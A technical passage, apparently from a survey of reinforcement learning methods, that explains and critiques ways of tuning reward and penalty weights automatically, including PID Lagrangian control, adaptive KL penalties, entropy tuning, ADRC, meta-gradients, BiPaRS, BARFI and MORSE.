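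Stooke and colleagues tested proportional control with PPO on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. They averaged the results for each setting over four runs. On all four tasks, adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training for a wide range of $K_I$ below 0.1. At larger values, the integral term dominated.

In these tests, raising $K_I$ without a proportional term made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared. This can also happen in the example if the learner starts at the limit with $m = 0$. The learner climbs to 2.47 when $a$ is 0.25, to 1.71 when $a$ is 4 and to 1.19 when $a$ is 100, because a faster controller stops the climb sooner. But on the Doggo button task, a $K_I$ of 0.1 made the weights swing between extremes, and the robot got lower returns. A $K_I$ of 0.001 with a proportional term kept the weights fairly steady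 and returns high.

### Discrete steps and stale measurements

Real controllers and learners take discrete steps, which make oscillation more dangerous. Suppose $x$ and $m$ in the basic example both move by $h$ times their rate of change, each using the other's old value. If $a$ is above 1/4, each step multiplies the size of the oscillation by

$$\sqrt{1 - h + a h^2}$$

This is greater than 1 whenever $ah > 1$. With $a = 4$ and $h = 0.5$, the swings grow by about 22% per step until a bound on $x$ or $m$ stops them.

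The order of the updates makes a large difference. If the controller updates $m$ from the latest cost and the learner then uses the new $m$, the loop is stable for any step size below 2 as long as

$$a < \frac{4-2h}{h^2}$$

With $h = 0.25$, $a$ can be as high as 56, compared with 4 when both updates use old values. At $a = 4$ and $h = 0.5$, the oscillation shrinks by 29% per step instead of growing by 22%. Stooke and colleagues' algorithm uses this safer order.

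Using old values has the same effect as delaying the controller's cost measurement by one update. An engineer who updates the multiplier from an occasional evaluation or a heavily smoothed cost therefore needs a much lower rate than one who uses the latest batch.

Discrete steps also limit the proportional term, which removes oscillation in continuous time but can cause it when the steps are too large. With $h = 0.5$, $b = 3$ and only the proportional term acting, each step multiplies the distance of $x$ from its resting point by $1 - 0.5 \times 4 = -1$, so $x$ jumps from one side to the other forever.

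### Reacting to a rising cost

The full controller adds a *derivative* term, which responds to increases in cost before the cost reaches the limit. The combination is called PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$I \leftarrow \max(0,\; I + J_C - d)$$
$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\,(J_C-d) + K_I\,I + K_D\max\big(0,\; J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}}\big)\Big)$$

In the example, a derivative term of strength $c$ divides the speed at which $x$ rises by $1+c$, so at a strength of 1 the cost rises half as fast. The term responds only to increases, so the cost can still fall at full speed. If the term also responded to decreases, it would act like extra mass on the spring, and oscillation would begin at $a = 1/(4(1+c))$ instead of $1/4$.

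On the Doggo button task, the derivative term removed the overshoot that remained with integral or proportional-integral control. In another test, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 partway through training for Point, the simplest robot in Safety Gym, and the derivative term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit.

The derivative term, like the rate of improvement, is sensitive to noise. Stooke and colleagues compare costs 15 updates apart and smooth the derivative and proportional terms with moving averages to cope with noisy estimates.

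Ignoring decreases also biases the multiplier upward. If the true cost is constant and each measurement has a standard error of 5, the positive part of the difference between successive measurements still averages 2.8 from noise alone. The integral term can offset this by decreasing, but only while it has accumulated enough to do so.

### When no policy can meet the limit

Integral control works only if a large enough penalty can bring the cost down to the limit. Suppose that in the example $x$ can't fall below 1.5, perhaps because some hazards are unavoidable. The violation is then always at least 0.5, so with $a = 4$ the multiplier grows by at least 2 per unit of time indefinitely, which control engineers call *integral windup*.

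Windup does lasting damage because the learner cannot respond to anything else until the accumulated penalty unwinds. If the multiplier $m$ has reached 100 and the designer relaxes the limit to 2, $x$ stays at 1.5 and $m$ falls by 2 per unit of time. The learner starts to pursue its reward again only when $m$ drops below 1.5, about 49 units later.

A cap on the multiplier $\lambda$ limits the damage only if it is low enough. With weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, a multiplier of 100 leaves the task reward with about 1% of the total weight, while a cap of 9 would leave it with at least 10%. The cap should also apply to the running sum $I$. Otherwise the sum keeps growing while $\lambda$ is at its maximum, and recovery takes just as long as it would without a cap.

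The opposite kind of windup occurs when the cost stays well below its limit. Without the lower bound of zero on $I$, 100 updates at a cost of 5 and a limit of 25 would build up a sum of −2,000. The cost could then stay at 45 for another 100 updates before the integral term imposed any penalty.

If a multiplier keeps climbing while the cost stays level, the limit may be impossible to meet, or the learner may not have found a policy that meets it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested eight constrained algorithms in *Safety-Gymnasium*, an expanded version of Safety Gym, on a task in which a racing car presses buttons. All eight finished with costs between 1.19 and 5.23 times the limit.

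### Tuning the gains

The plain method has a starting multiplier and a learning rate to set, while the PID version has three gains. Ji and colleagues describe what happens when each of these settings is wrong.

| Setting | Their default | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting multiplier | 0.001 | Exploration is safer, but the robot may fail at its task | The robot is slow to explore safe behaviour |
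| Multiplier learning rate | 0.035 | Strong oscillation and slow convergence | Slow convergence |
| $K_P$ | 0.1 | The multiplier oscillates and performance falls | The multiplier reacts slowly |
| $K_I$ | 0.01 | The multiplier overreacts to past errors | – |
| $K_D$ | 0.01 | The multiplier reacts to noise and may become unstable | The response to changing costs is late or inaccurate |

Slow convergence appears in both columns for the learning rate, so it isn't enough to diagnose the problem. Plotting the cost and the multiplier together is more useful. If both oscillate and the multiplier peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost, the integral term is too strong for the available damping. If the cost stays above the limit while the multiplier rises slowly, the learning rate is probably too low.

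Ji and colleagues update the plain multiplier with Adam, so the method is not true integral control. Adam largely cancels differences in scale, and a steady violation of 5 therefore raises the multiplier by about 0.035 per update, the same as a steady violation of 50. The controller responds mainly to how long a violation has lasted rather than to its size.

The gains also depend on units. In the example, measuring the cost in units ten times smaller makes every violation ten times larger. The multiplier then grows ten times faster and each unit of it has ten times the effect, so the effective $a$ is 100 times as high. The scale of the rewards matters too, because rewards ten times larger need a multiplier ten times larger to balance them. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. With this correction, a simple robot learned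 almost identically whether they multiplied its rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

Ji and colleagues found that PID control made severe violations less common during training than the plain multiplier did. The final policies give a less favourable picture. Across the 26 tasks in their main comparison, the final cost was above the limit on 11 tasks with PID control and on 7 with the plain multiplier. Both used one set of defaults for all tasks, so better gains might reverse the order, but adding proportional and derivative terms clearly doesn't remove the need for tuning. (A later section compares automatic multipliers with well-chosen fixed ones.)

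The starting multiplier needs particular care when the policy has already been trained. In the example, when a safe policy starts exactly at the limit but with $m = 0$, the measure climbs to 1.71 before the controller brings it back. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, study policies trained on recorded data, which come without a matching multiplier. They argue that the mismatch can slow further training even when the critic is accurate. They use a PID controller to adapt the multiplier quickly instead of searching for the right starting value.

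On one task, Chen and colleagues' pretrained policy did worse after ordinary fine-tuning than a policy trained from scratch. The fine-tuned policy stayed far below the cost limit and gained little reward. They attribute such failures partly to the multiplier and partly to a critic that overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier.

### Keeping a language model near its starting point

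Reinforcement learning can move a language model far from its starting point, for instance towards odd text that happens to score well. Many training methods therefore subtract a penalty for the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The penalty's weight, β, is hard to choose in advance, but a designer may know roughly how much divergence is acceptable.

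Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adjust β to hold the divergence at a target:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

If the divergence is 10% above its target, β rises by 1%. Each update can change β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Because each error changes β permanently, the rule is closer to integral control applied to the logarithm of β than to proportional control, which is how Ziegler and colleagues describe it. *JudgePanel*'s weight rule has the same structure, so it can lag and overshoot in the same way.

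Multiplying β by a positive factor keeps it positive but doesn't prevent windup. If the divergence stays at least 20% below its target for 500 updates, β shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original value. Recovering then takes roughly 500 updates at the maximum increase. A lower bound on β avoids this long recovery.

Later published methods often handle the KL penalty more simply. *DeepSeekMath* uses a constant KL weight of 0.04. DAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, removes the penalty because such models may need to move far from their starting point. Leading laboratories rarely publish these settings, so it is unclear how widely the adaptive rule is still used.

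### Keeping a policy random enough

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for training robots, rewards the policy for its entropy so that it keeps exploring. The first version needed a hand-chosen weight on entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replaced it with a multiplier that rises when entropy is too low:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \eta\,(H_{\text{target}} - H)$$

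Here $H$ is the policy's average entropy, α is the weight on it and η is a learning rate. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −3 for the hopper's three torques. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions. A value of −1 per joint corresponds to choosing each torque uniformly at random from an interval of width 0.37, out of a full range of 2.

Entropy and KL divergence are easier to control than the number of hazards a robot touches. The controller can estimate both with little noise from the policy's own probabilities, and both respond within a few policy updates, so a plain integral rule is often adequate. Success with entropy tuning is therefore weak evidence that the same rule will work for a cost that depends on whole episodes. SAC-Lag, the algorithm Chen and colleagues use for fine-tuning, has both an entropy weight and a cost multiplier.

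### Estimating the disturbance

A PID controller has fixed gains, but the learner's behaviour keeps changing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, address this with *active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC). They model the cost $x$ as

$$x'' = f - \lambda$$

where $f$ includes everything that affects the cost apart from the multiplier, such as new skills and measurement noise. The controller estimates $f$ from recent costs and sets λ to cancel it.

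It also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target $r$, which starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. If the cost starts steady at 65, the limit is 25 and the approach rate is 0.1 per update, the target is about 54 after 10 updates and 27 after 50. This avoids a sudden penalty at the start, but it tolerates some early violations.

After some algebra, the estimate of $f$ disappears from the formula. What remains is a PID controller that follows $r$ and has linked gains:

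$$K_P = k_1 + \omega k_2, \qquad K_I = \omega k_1, \qquad K_D = k_2 + \omega$$

By default, $k_1$ is 0.1 and $k_2$ is 0.01. ω determines how quickly the estimate of $f$ adapts, and the controller sets ω during training according to how abruptly the cost has been changing. If ω is 1, the integral gain is 10 times that of the PID baseline, and the derivative gain is about 100 times that of the baseline. Part of ADRC's advantage may therefore come from higher gains, which an engineer could also try in an ordinary PID controller.

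Zhang and colleagues mainly compare ADRC with the plain multiplier and with PID control. The table shows the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit of 25, averaged over five runs. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO, and TD3 is an algorithm that reuses stored experience.

| Learner and task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, car pressing buttons | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
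| PPO, car pushing a box | 68.5% | 62.4% | 42.2% |
| PPO, racing car reaching goals | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| TRPO, racing car reaching goals | 64.3% | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| TD3, racing car reaching goals | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

The gains with PPO and TRPO are large, but results vary widely between runs. For PPO on the racing-car task, the standard deviation is 25 points with PID and 22 with ADRC, so the 25-point improvement is less than two standard errors.

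The paper's headline result is a reduction in violations of up to 74%. This matches a single comparison with PID control, for PPO on the racing-car task with $k_1$ lowered to 0.01. Violations there fell from 79.25% to 20.43% of episodes. However, the appendix lists 20.43% for TRPO on a different task and 23.83% for this comparison, which would be a reduction of 70%. At the default settings in the table above, the reduction on the same task is 35%.

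Zhang and colleagues also removed the controller's two new parts one at a time. For PPO on the racing-car task, violations occurred in 33% of episodes with the full controller and 79% with the PID baseline. Fixing the target or fixing the gains at the baseline's values gave rates of 54% and 65%. Both parts therefore appear to help, although the paper's two tables differ on which change produced which rate.

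These controllers regulate the average cost, so the share of episodes above the limit is an awkward measure of them. A controller that held the average exactly at the limit of 25 would leave roughly half the episodes above it. Pushing the average well below the limit reduces that share but can lower the reward. On a version of Hopper with a speed limit, PID kept the average cost at 24.4, and 39.3% of episodes exceeded the limit. ADRC with TRPO reduced that share to 0.9%, but its average cost was 12.0 and its average reward was 25% lower than PID's.

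## Following the gradient of the task metric through the learner

Feedback control works when the designer knows which way to move a weight. If a robot touches too many hazards, the penalty for touching them should rise. With several shaping rewards, the right direction is often unclear. For example, a hopper that rarely succeeds may need more weight on speed or more on survival. A controller can find the direction by calculating the *meta-gradient*, the derivative that shows how a small change in each weight would alter the task metric once the learner has trained on the new weights.

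### Looking one update ahead

Let $M(\theta)$ be the expected task metric of a policy with parameters θ, and let $g_i = \nabla J_i(\theta)$ be the gradient of reward $i$. With learning rate α, one plain policy-gradient update gives

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\sum_i w_i\,g_i$$

The weight $w_i$ affects the new parameters only through the term $\alpha w_i g_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial M(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = \alpha\,\nabla M(\theta')\cdot g_i$$

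The dot product is positive when training on reward $i$ also moves the policy in a direction that improves the task metric. The controller changes each weight by a small multiple of the corresponding dot product.

Suppose a hopper's policy has two parameters, the task gradient is (1, 0), the gradient for speed is (0.5, 1) and the gradient for survival is (−0.2, 2). The dot products are 0.5 for speed and −0.2 for survival. If the learning rate and the controller's step size multiply to 0.1, the weight on speed rises by 0.05 and the weight on survival falls by 0.02. Survival's large effect on the second parameter counts for nothing, because that parameter doesn't currently affect the task metric. (The gradient-based rule from Lu and colleagues takes similar dot products, but with the sum of the reward gradients in place of the task gradient.)

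The controller can estimate $\nabla M$ from episodes with the usual policy-gradient formula, using success as the reward.

A designer who can estimate $\nabla M$ could also train the learner on success directly. Adapting the reward weights instead helps mainly when success is too rare for direct training. The estimate of $\nabla M$ may then be too noisy to update thousands of policy parameters, but the controller uses it to compute only one number per reward, and can average those numbers over many updates. Meanwhile, the shaping rewards give the learner feedback at every step.

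### Short-horizon bias

A reward that helps only later can have a negative dot product now. In the hopper example, let the first parameter $x$ be the length of each hop and the second, $y$, the number of extra hops before the robot falls. The task metric is the distance covered, $M = x(1+y)$, and its gradient is $(1+y,\, x)$. At the start both parameters are zero, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Its second component is zero because extra hops add no distance while the robot hops on the spot.

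The table shows the distance covered if the reward gradients stay constant, the learning rate is 0.01 and the weight on speed is 1.

| Updates | Survival weight of 0 | Survival weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00505 | 0.00408 |
| 50 | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

Removing the survival reward increases the distance by 24% after one update but reduces it by 31% after 400. A one-step controller would therefore start by reducing a weight that helps later in training. In this example it would later correct the mistake, because the survival reward's dot product turns positive once the hops are long enough. By then, however, a real learner may have settled into a policy that makes it fall.

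Wu, Ren and colleagues named this problem and studied it for learning rates in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018). Their main example is a loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Noisy gradients make the parameters bounce in the steep directions. Lowering the learning rate reduces the bouncing immediately, which looks better over a short horizon, but it also slows progress in the shallow directions. In their neural-network experiments, tuning over a 100-step horizon produced learning rates several orders of magnitude too small.

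Wu and colleagues did not test reward weights, but scaling all the weights together acts like changing the learning rate, so a controller with a short horizon could shrink every weight to reduce noise. Requiring the weights to sum to one prevents this, but the controller could still lower the weight on a reward whose benefit comes late.

Wu and colleagues also found that greedy choices are optimal if the gradients have no noise, or if the curvature of the loss and the noise are both equal in all directions. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. Scoring the controller over a longer stretch of training can avoid the bias. *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ziki, 2025) scores a controller on the task reward from a learner's entire training run.

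### From planners to learners

In 2010, Sorg and colleagues used gradient ascent to design rewards for agents that plan. A planner computes its actions from its reward function, so the reward's parameters determine the planner's behaviour just as a network's parameters determine a policy. They could therefore describe their method as a generalisation of ordinary policy gradient and prove that it converges. The planner doesn't learn, so a new reward changes its behaviour immediately.

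*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* extended the idea to agents that learn. Its method, LIRPG, trains a second neural network to produce an extra reward for each state and action. The learner trains on the sum of this reward and the task reward, and the second network follows the one-step meta-gradient of the task reward.

Strictly, estimating $\nabla M(\theta')$ requires new episodes from the updated policy. LIRPG saves data by reusing the old episodes and correcting for the change in each action's probability. But this reuse can bias the controller, because the same random events affect both gradients in the dot product. For example, if the errors in the two estimates have a covariance of 0.001 for each of 5,000 parameters, they add 5 to the expected dot product, ten times the 0.5 for speed in the example above. Using separate episodes for the two gradients avoids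 this bias.

LIRPG improved the scores of A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% on nine of them. But LIRPG's scores are the best from a search over 24 combinations of two settings for each game, while A2C alone kept its default settings.

The PPO experiments used five simulated robots, without tuning for individual tasks, and delayed the task reward so that it arrived only every 20 steps. After 1 million steps, averaged over ten runs, LIRPG had improved performance on four robots and reduced it on the fifth, Ant. It beat a constant bonus for staying alive on four of the five and matched it on the other. On three robots, a policy trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards. It did better on HalfCheetah and worse on Hopper. The learned reward had therefore captured much of the information in the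 task reward.

### What BiPaRS showed about harmful shaping rewards

LIRPG has to invent a reward from scratch. In 2020, Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, studied how to use a reward that a designer has already written. Their method, BiPaRS, learns a weight on the shaping reward for each state and action. It comes in three versions, which differ in how they estimate the effect of the weights on the policy:

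- *Explicit mapping* gives the policy the current weight as an extra input and differentiates with respect to that input.
- *Meta-gradient learning* differentiates through the latest update only, like LIRPG.
- *Incremental meta-gradient learning* also carries forward the effects of earlier updates.

For constant weights, the incremental version works as follows. Let $D$ be the matrix of derivatives of the policy parameters with respect to the weights, $G$ the matrix whose columns are the reward gradients $g_i$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted reward with respect to the policy parameters. Each update changes $D$ to

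$$D_{k+1} = (I + \alpha H)\,D_k + \alpha G$$

The last term is the one-step effect. The first term adjusts the accumulated effect of earlier updates, because changing the policy's parameters also changes its gradient. $D$ has one entry for each pair of a policy parameter and a weight parameter, so it is practical for three weights but not for large weight networks.

Hu and colleagues tested all three versions on a cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 for dropping the pole and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping reward gave 0.1 for pushes that reduced the pole's lean. With discrete actions, PPO alone reached about 170 steps, while all the methods that used this reward came close to 200.

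They then reversed the shaping reward, so that it penalised the same pushes by 0.1. Learners that simply added the harmful reward performed badly throughout. Under BiPaRS, the average weight became negative, which turned the penalty back into a bonus. With continuous actions, the two meta-gradient versions came very close to the roughly 180 steps that PPO had reached without shaping, while explicit mapping reached only 130. With discrete actions, the two meta-gradient versions exceeded PPO's result.

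This harm was easy to repair because, as one NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) pointed out, the reversed reward still contained a useful signal and just needed inverting. A controller restricted to non-negative weights could only have switched it off. Random shaping rewards between −1 and 1 were harder to repair. The best versions reached about 170 steps with continuous actions and 150 with discrete ones, so the learners would have done better with no shaping.

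Hu and colleagues also tried a single weight for all states. The agent learned better and faster with it than with the state-dependent versions, both when the shaping reward was helpful in every state and when it was harmful in every state. State-dependent weights did best only in the test where the reward was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. It therefore makes sense to start with one weight per reward, and to add state-dependent weights only if there is reason to think that a reward's usefulness varies between states.

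Another experiment by Hu and colleagues helps to show whether the weights needed to change during training. They fixed the weights learned for the harmful reward and trained new policies with them. These policies learned much faster than the original ones and ended up better than PPO without shaping. The controller had found useful weights, but changing them during training had slowed the learner down.

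In tests on five simulated robots, the shaping reward encouraged low torque, which conflicted with the task. The two meta-gradient versions did far better than the other shaping methods on Hopper. Torque fell and then rose as the controller corrected the weights. But these tests did not include PPO without shaping, and a designer who suspects that the shaping reward is harmful can remove it.

### The gradient at the best response

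The incremental rule suggests a way to look ahead to convergence. If the weights stay fixed and the learner converges, $D$ stops changing. Setting $D_{k+1} = D_k$ in the rule gives $HD = -G$, which does not contain the learning rate.

The *implicit function theorem* gives the same result without following the updates. At the best response $\theta^*$, the gradient of the weighted reward is zero:

$$\sum_j w_j \nabla J_j(\theta^*) = 0$$

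If $w_i$ changes slightly, $\theta^*$ must move so that the sum remains zero. Differentiating with respect to $w_i$ gives

$$g_i + H\,\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial w_i} = 0$$

If $H$ is invertible, the long-run effect on the task metric is therefore

$$\frac{\partial M(\theta^*)}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla M(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

The second derivatives in $H$ are with respect to the policy parameters. The MORSE paper's formula mixes up the symbols for the policy and the reward weights, so it is not safe to implement as printed.

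The earlier example of a robot moving at speed $v$, with weighted reward $v - wv^2$, provides a check on the formula. At $w = 0.5$, the best speed is 1, $H = -1$, and the gradient of the effort reward is −2, so the formula predicts that speed changes by −2 per unit of weight. Raising $w$ to 0.51 should lower the speed to 0.98, which matches the exact answer, 1/1.02, to two decimal places.

The long-run gradient for a reward weight can have the opposite sign from the one-step gradient. Suppose the hopper's two rewards have the same gradients as before, a penalty on large parameters balances them at the best response, and the task gradient is now (1, 0.05). The one-step dot products are 0.55 for speed and −0.1 for survival. If the curvature $-H$ is 1 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, the long-run values are 1.0 and 0.8, so both weights should rise. The low curvature lets the second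 parameter move a long way before the learner settles, so survival's effect on that parameter matters much more in the long run.

### Approximating the inverse

A policy with 5,000 parameters has an $H$ with 25 million entries, and inverting it is expensive. The usual solution is a *Neumann series*, the matrix version of the geometric series $1/(1-r) = 1 + r + r^2 + \dots$:

$$(-H)^{-1} \approx \eta\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}(I+\eta H)^i$$

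where η is a small scaling factor. Multiplying the series by a vector requires only products of $H$ with vectors, and standard software can compute these without ever storing $H$.

The first term alone is the one-step gradient, and each further term accounts for one more learner update near the best response. Stopping the series early therefore brings back short-horizon bias. In the example with η = 1, survival's derivative is −0.1 with one term, 0.07 with three and 0.21 with five, compared with 0.8 for the full series.

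In a direction with curvature $c$, each term is $1-\eta c$ times the previous one, so the series converges only if $\eta c$ is between 0 and 2. With $\eta = 3$ and a curvature of 1, the terms double in size and alternate in sign. The correct inverse is 1, but the first five running totals are 3, −3, 9, −15 and 33.

A smaller η fixes this but requires more terms. If the curvature is negative, though, the series diverges for every positive η. Negative curvature means the learner is not at a maximum, usually because it hasn't finished training. An L2 penalty, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, can help by adding the same positive amount to the curvature in every direction. Xie and colleagues advise monitoring the series and skipping the weight update if it diverges.

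### BARFI

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) introduces BARFI, a controller that uses the implicit gradient. BARFI learns state-dependent weights on the task reward and on an auxiliary reward. It also learns an additional reward and the learner's discount factor. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas differentiating through every learner update takes more memory as the number of updates grows, because the software has to store each one.

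They also explain why even an exact gradient can be useless. A small change in the weights often leaves the best policy unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and a slightly larger change can alter the policy abruptly. This happens in the three-action problem discussed earlier when the learner always picks a single action. An L2 penalty or an entropy term makes the best response change gradually, which gives the controller a nonzero gradient to follow.

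The table shows the average task reward with REINFORCE as the learner. CartPole is the pole-balancing task, here with a maximum reward of 500. In MountainCar, a car earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top of a hill.

| Task | Auxiliary reward | Rewards simply added | BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | For actions of a good policy | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| CartPole | For actions of a bad policy | 9.0 | 475.5 |
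| MountainCar | For actions of a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar | For high speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

BARFI lost little performance when the auxiliary reward was good and avoided severe failure when it was bad. On a grid with a bonus of 50 for entering the centre square, the ordinary learner circled the centre forever, while BARFI learned to penalise that square and reached the goal. However, Gupta and colleagues did not compare BARFI with a learner trained on the task reward alone, which is what a designer would have after deleting a bad auxiliary reward.

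Another experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with four times the usual penalty for effort. Only BARFI and a variant that differentiates through every update made progress. This shows that the gradient can correct a badly chosen weight. However, the controller adjusted only that weight and a constant, and the policy network had a single hidden layer of 32 units, so a small sweep over the weight would have been a strong competitor.

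In practice, BARFI only approximates the long-run gradient. Between weight changes, the learner makes 15 updates on stored episodes, starting from its previous parameters, and may not converge. For HalfCheetah, the series has six terms with η = 0.0005. In any direction with curvature below 40, its result is within 5% of six times the one-step result. It recovers 90% of the true inverse only where the curvature is about 640 or more. BARFI may therefore still have short-horizon bias in the weakly curved directions, where looking ahead matters most.

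### Restarting when the gradient stalls

MORSE, which Xie and colleagues published in December 2025, combines the implicit gradient with restarts. They motivate it with a version of CartPole in which the cart must stay up for 100 steps and finish to the right. Success gives a reward of 100. The shaping rewards encourage survival and being far enough to the right, and penalise actions that match those of a simple balancing program.

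Over ten trials, learners reached a success rate of 30% with gradient updates alone and 50% when the controller also reset the weights every five updates. With so few trials, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The resets also did no better than a grid search over fixed weights, which reached about 50%.

To find out why controllers that follow the gradient get stuck, Xie and colleagues drew about 100 random weightings of the three rewards for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and trained a separate policy with each. The resulting map of performance has many separate peaks, so a controller that climbs from a random starting point will often stop on a low one. Some of the unevenness may be an artefact of the map, because a lucky or unlucky training run can look like a peak or a valley, and plotting three weights in two dimensions puts different weightings side by side.

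MORSE follows the gradient until performance stops improving. It then restarts with a probability of one minus the current success rate, so a policy that succeeds 80% of the time has a 20% chance of restarting. To choose new reward weights, it draws random candidates and favours those least like the weights it has already tried. It measures novelty by the prediction errors of a small network trained on past weights, since these errors tend to be larger for unfamiliar weights. After a restart, it also resets the whole policy network and the last layer of the critic.

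Xie and colleagues first tested the outer loop without a learner. They generated 30 artificial functions of two weights, with values between 0 and 1, and searched each from ten starting points for 100 steps. The table shows the average value found.

| Type of function | Gradient only | Restart every 10 updates | MORSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat with narrow spikes | 0.200 | 0.102 | 0.873 |
| Smooth polynomial | 0.832 | 0.690 | 0.799 |
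| Random neural network | 0.945 | 0.695 | 0.946 |
| Average | 0.659 | 0.496 | 0.873 |

Periodic restarts did worse than none because they also abandoned good weights. Restarts triggered by poor performance avoided this, but they beat the plain gradient only on the spiky functions. On the other two types, the plain gradient did about as well or slightly better. Choosing new weights by novelty mattered less than choosing when to restart, since picking the weights at random averaged 0.840.

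MORSE's restart rule benefits from a task metric whose highest possible value is 1. If the best achievable success rate on a robot task is 60%, MORSE still has a 40% chance of abandoning the best weights each time it checks a stalled run. In that case, the designer should set the target to a realistic success rate and save the best weights and policy before each restart.

### MORSE on robots

The main experiments covered eight simulated tasks with two to nine rewards each: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, a quadcopter, a four-legged robot with two versions of its reward, and a robot arm reaching for a target or lifting a cube. Each experiment used eight random seeds. Xie and colleagues compared MORSE with gradient updates alone, which they consider equivalent to BARFI, and with fixed weights that experts had tuned.

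MORSE outperformed gradient updates on every task and came close to the expert weights. On the first three robots, widening the weight range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] sharply reduced the performance of gradient updates but had little effect on MORSE.

The test favoured the expert weights. For the first three robots, Xie and colleagues trained a policy on those weights and then set the success criteria so that it would succeed more than 90% of the time. MORSE could therefore match the expert weights but had little room to beat them. The result still matters because MORSE started from random weights and received only the success criteria and the separate rewards.

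They also removed parts of MORSE one at a time on the three robots with the wider range of weights:

- Without gradient updates, performance fell, so restarts alone were not enough.
- With restarts at fixed intervals, the controller left good weights and final performance fell.
- With random new weights instead of novel ones, Hopper changed little, but the search took longer on Walker2d.
- Without resetting the policy, the learner explored too little to adapt to the new weights.

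MORSE resets the policy along with the weights, so each restart is close to starting a new training run. The method is therefore partly a search over separate runs, in which the gradient improves each candidate. Xie and colleagues did not compare it with a sweep of fixed weights given the same total training, so the benefit of changing weights within a run remains uncertain.

The MORSE paper recommends letting the policy converge before each weight update, changing the weights slowly, especially early on, and narrowing their permitted range as far as prior knowledge allows. The paper's own settings give the policy little time to converge. On Hopper, the controller changes the weights after every five rounds of data collection, or about 82,000 steps, whereas the LIRPG runs on the same robot lasted 1 million steps. If the time between restarts is too short, MORSE discards good weights before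 the policy has adapted to them, but a longer interval allows fewer restarts.

Xie and colleagues also used MORSE only to find weights. They ran it eight times on the quadcopter, varying only the target position. They then fixed each set of weights and trained new policies while also randomising the robot's mass and starting pose. These policies did about as well as policies trained on the expert weights. As with BiPaRS, the final weights remained useful without the controller.

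### When gradients are enough

Following the gradient is reasonable when there are few rewards to weight, the task metric changes smoothly with the weights, the starting weights are decent, and the learner succeeds often enough to provide a signal. Xie and colleagues name similar conditions and argue that real robot tasks rarely meet them.

The success rate is the easiest condition to check. If 1% of episodes succeed, a batch of 50 contains no successes 61% of the time, and the estimate of $\nabla M$ is then zero. Larger batches or a graded metric, such as distance covered, can help. Comparing neighbouring weightings, as recommended earlier, also tests for smoothness if each weighting is run with at least two seeds to separate real differences from noise. If success stays low and the weights have stopped moving, more gradient updates are unlikely to help, and the controller should restart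 from different weights.

The one-step gradient is the simplest version to try first. It needs no inverse, and one extra backward pass gives the dot products for all the rewards. The implicit gradient is worth its complexity only if the learner nearly converges between weight changes and the series has enough terms to capture the long-run effect. When Xie and colleagues compared a meta-gradient with the implicit gradient, the two performed about equally well without restarts, possibly because both got stuck.

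A small sweep over the weights also works well when there are few rewards and the landscape is smooth. The gradient therefore has its clearest advantage when repeated runs are impractical, or when the weights must vary between states and there are too many combinations to sweep.

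## Searching for weights with bandits, populations and learned agents

A controller can avoid derivatives by trying different weights and comparing the results, as MORSE's random resets partly do. It needs only a score for each trial, so the task metric can be as coarse as a win or a loss, and the learner can be any program.

Trial and error needs more measurement because it compares weightings one by one, whereas one backward pass gives the one-step gradient for every reward. Suppose two hopper weightings lead to success rates of 50% and 55%. With 50 test episodes each, the standard error of the difference is 10 percentage points, twice the difference itself. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes 800 episodes per weighting.

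### Agent57 chooses among fixed weightings

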